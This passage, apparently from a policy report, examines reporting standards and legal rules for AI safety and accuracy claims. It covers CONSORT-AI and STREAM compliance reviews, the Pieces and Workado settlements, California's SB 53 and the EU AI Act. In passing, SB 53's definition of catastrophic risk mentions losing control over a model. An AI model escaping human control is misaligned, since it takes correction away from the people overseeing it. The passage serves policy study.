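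Some test details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. METR has done something similar by stating whether redactions affected its conclusions.

CONSORT-AI is out of date on systems that keep learning after release. Its creators left them out because in 2020 they knew of no real examples in health care. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, add that the checklist has no items for a chatbot's system prompt or settings. These can affect its behavior as much as the model version does. OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic in one night by changing its system prompt, so two trials could name the same model but test products that behave differently.

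### How far researchers and developers comply

Several reviews have measured compliance with CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials, mostly of older kinds of AI. Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all about language models.

| Item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
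|---|---|---|
| Version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36.5% |
| Human interaction with the AI | 97% | 34% |

The last two rows do not show that reporting has got worse, because the two teams scored items differently. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues excluded those items and gave credit only when a report covered every part of an item. Naming GPT-4o, for example, was not enough if the report didn't state whether the model had changed during the trial.

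In the review by Martindale and colleagues, median compliance across the whole checklist was 90%, even though trials rarely reported the AI system's version. Several of the review's authors had helped write CONSORT-AI, so they had some interest in finding that it worked. Trials that cited the checklist had a median of 96%, compared with 84% for those that cited no guideline, but careful researchers may be more likely to cite one.

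There is less evidence on DECIDE-AI. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma. On average, the studies reported 30.3% of the AI-specific items and 84.7% of the general ones. None cited DECIDE-AI, though nine were published before it. The highest-scoring study dates from 2020.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. All three reports predate the standard, so the scores reflect normal practice rather than a failure to follow it. All three failed the same seven criteria. For example, no developer included a sample question or stated clearly what result would have changed its conclusion.

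In one of their examples, OpenAI tested o3 on questions about virology experiments and found no improvement over its earlier o1 model, with both scoring 59%. Each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had disclosed its format but not that the easier format might be unable to detect progress, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in this area than o1.

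Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests. The researchers had helped to create STREAM, but usually two of them scored each test independently, and they invited the companies to dispute the results.

Companies don't have to follow any of these standards in a blog post, and few journals require them. Of the 52 journals in Martindale and colleagues' review, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about mental health would have met STREAM's criterion on agreement between graders, because it reported 71 to 77% agreement. It would have failed the criterion on blinding, but no rule required OpenAI to meet either criterion.

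### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Consumer law applies to what a company publishes about itself. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same figure.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company, whose product was in use at at least four major Texas hospitals. His office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The settlement does not contain the words "likely inaccurate", and Paxton's office did not publish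 its own error rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement covered only its reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. The company had devised its own severity scale, and it pointed out that the industry had no common one.

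Under the settlement, Pieces must explain clearly what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to verify its products' performance and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the products are for, and what risks they pose to patients. The terms last five years, though the attorney general can end them after one year at the company's request.

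Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review notes. No court ruled on the company's advertised figure. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's section on *Voluntary Compliance*, voluntary compliance agreements go to a district court for approval, but a judge can approve one without deciding whether the advertisement was true.

The public therefore still doesn't know whether the rate was right. To support it, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 cases and find no severe errors. The duty to define the metric is still useful, because the rate is ambiguous without a unit. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, there would be about 54 errors. If the unit were sentences, and the summaries were as long as the 29-sentence notes in the study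 by Asgari and colleagues, there would be almost 1,600.

### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1980s policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim *before* publishing it. Suppose the company with the health chat assistant announces, without testing, that unsafe answers have halved. The company has broken the rule even if a trial confirms the figure a year later.

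The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its claim. A company that advertises a level of proof, for example with the words "doctors found", must have at least that proof. For other claims, the FTC considers the kind of product, the harm that a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC generally expects randomised trials in people for claims about health benefits, according to its 2022 guidance. The claim "Our update prevents suicides" would probably need such a trial, while "Clinicians rated fewer of our test responses as undesired" might not.

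The FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy claim in its case against Workado, whose software classifies text as written by a person or an AI. Workado advertised an accuracy above 98% for all types of AI-written text, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that the FTC cited independent tests showing 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

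The complaint offers a likely explanation. Workado claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it had trained the underlying model almost entirely on academic writing, according to FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a law firm's summary of the case. A detector trained this way can do well on student essays and badly on the web pages that its customers want to check. Workado may therefore have failed in the same way as a safety test whose cases differ from real use.

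The FTC approved the final order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement, and send the FTC annual compliance reports for four years. As in the Pieces case, the company settled, so no court tested the allegations.

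The Workado order sets no minimum number of test cases or raters. Shortly before, the FTC had been more specific in an order against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. That order required qualified people to test accuracy objectively, using methods that experts accept as reliable. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) concludes that the standard for AI is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A company that tested only 50 conversations could therefore not be sure that the FTC would accept them as evidence.

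In December 2025 the agency retreated from one kind of AI case when it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not what Rytr claimed about its accuracy, and the decision left the substantiation rule in place.

### Frontier developers in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of rules for testing AI compliance, the legislature acknowledges that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but finds that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

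The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a developer could truthfully report that it used none. A developer can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without defeating their purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

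SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is therefore weaker than the FTC's rule, which a developer can violate simply by lacking evidence for a claim.

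An error like the one METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, where the company counted a missing answer as a "no", would probably not break the law. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, so the error may not have been material. Anthropic could also argue that it acted in good faith.

Most of the safety claims that consumers see fall outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident, such as a weapons attack or a loss of control over a model, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm do not concern an incident of that kind, even if the harm affects many users.

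A federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in another way that it complies.

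Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, generally before release. The report includes their evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can see some of the raw evidence. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

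The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity, meaning the results hold outside the test. Other people must be able to reproduce the evaluations. SB 53 and the reporting standards have no such requirements.

These duties under the AI Act have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information, but this part of the act does not cover false statements to the public.

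| Rule | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI | Researchers, if a journal requires it | How they ran the study and what they found | Editors and readers | At publication | None in law, but a journal can reject the paper |
| STREAM | Developers that choose to follow it | How they tested for dangerous abilities | The public, or an independent body for sensitive details | With the model's report | None |
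| FTC substantiation rule | Companies that advertise to US consumers | A reasonable basis for objective claims | The FTC, if it investigates | The evidence must exist before the claim | An order, then over $50,000 for each later violation |
| Texas consumer law | Companies that do business in Texas | That their claims are not false or misleading | The attorney general, if he investigates | Usually after the claim | Up to $10,000 per violation |
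| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outsiders | The public | Before or at release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluations, safeguards and, with exceptions, independent tests | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Generally before release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

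### Whether fast-changing software needs trial-grade evidence

None of these laws requires a developer to run a randomised trial before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. Some people want such a requirement, and the studies of Penda's tool are a good argument for it. If the pilot's better records had been the only evidence, other clinics might have bought the tool expecting a benefit to patients that the trial later failed to show. Liu and colleagues add that AI errors can be hard to foresee, and that a widely used product can repeat the same error many times.

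Drug regulation is the usual model for such a requirement, but its history shows that trials are not enough. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Merck had run randomised trials of Vioxx but did not give patients and doctors an honest account of the results.

The main objection to requiring trials is the time they take. The results of Penda's trial of GPT-4o appeared more than a year after it began, and by then OpenAI had released several newer generations of models. A trial large enough to detect a modest benefit would take even longer. If regulators required a trial for every update, developers would either stop improving their products or test versions that nobody used any more.

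Delay can also cause harm. Suppose a chat assistant handles a million risky conversations a month and gives unsafe answers in 2% of them. If an update would halve that rate, each month of waiting means 10,000 more unsafe answers. If the update would instead raise the rate to 3%, each month after release adds 10,000. When the company thinks the update is more likely to help than harm and can withdraw it quickly, waiting a year for a trial is hard to justify. Waiting is easier to justify when the release is permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall them after finding a fault.

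Randomised trials are usually impossible for catastrophic risks such as biological attacks, so developers have to rely on tests of what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful ability. More rigorous reporting would make that uncertainty visible but would not remove it.

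Much of what makes a trial trustworthy can be done quickly. A company can, within days, choose its main outcome, randomise users and hide from raters which version they are rating. To detect a fall in unsafe answers from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about 4,700 conversations with each version. If a doctor takes three minutes to rate each conversation, 20 doctors could rate all 9,400 in about three working days. Finding out whether people came to harm takes longer, because the company must follow them for weeks or months. A company that updates its product every month therefore has a good excuse for skipping the follow-up, but not for skipping randomisation or blinding.

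One compromise is to run a full trial of a product once and then check each update with faster tests. The US Food and Drug Administration allows something similar for AI medical devices by approving a maker's plan for future changes. The compromise works only if the faster tests predict patient outcomes, and Penda's experience is a reason to doubt that better scores on written records predict them.

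The objection about delay applies to releasing an update, not to advertising it. A company can fix a dangerous fault immediately without announcing a percentage. If it later wants to announce one, it can report what its doctors found in the conversations they rated, and wait for the follow-up before telling users that they are safer.
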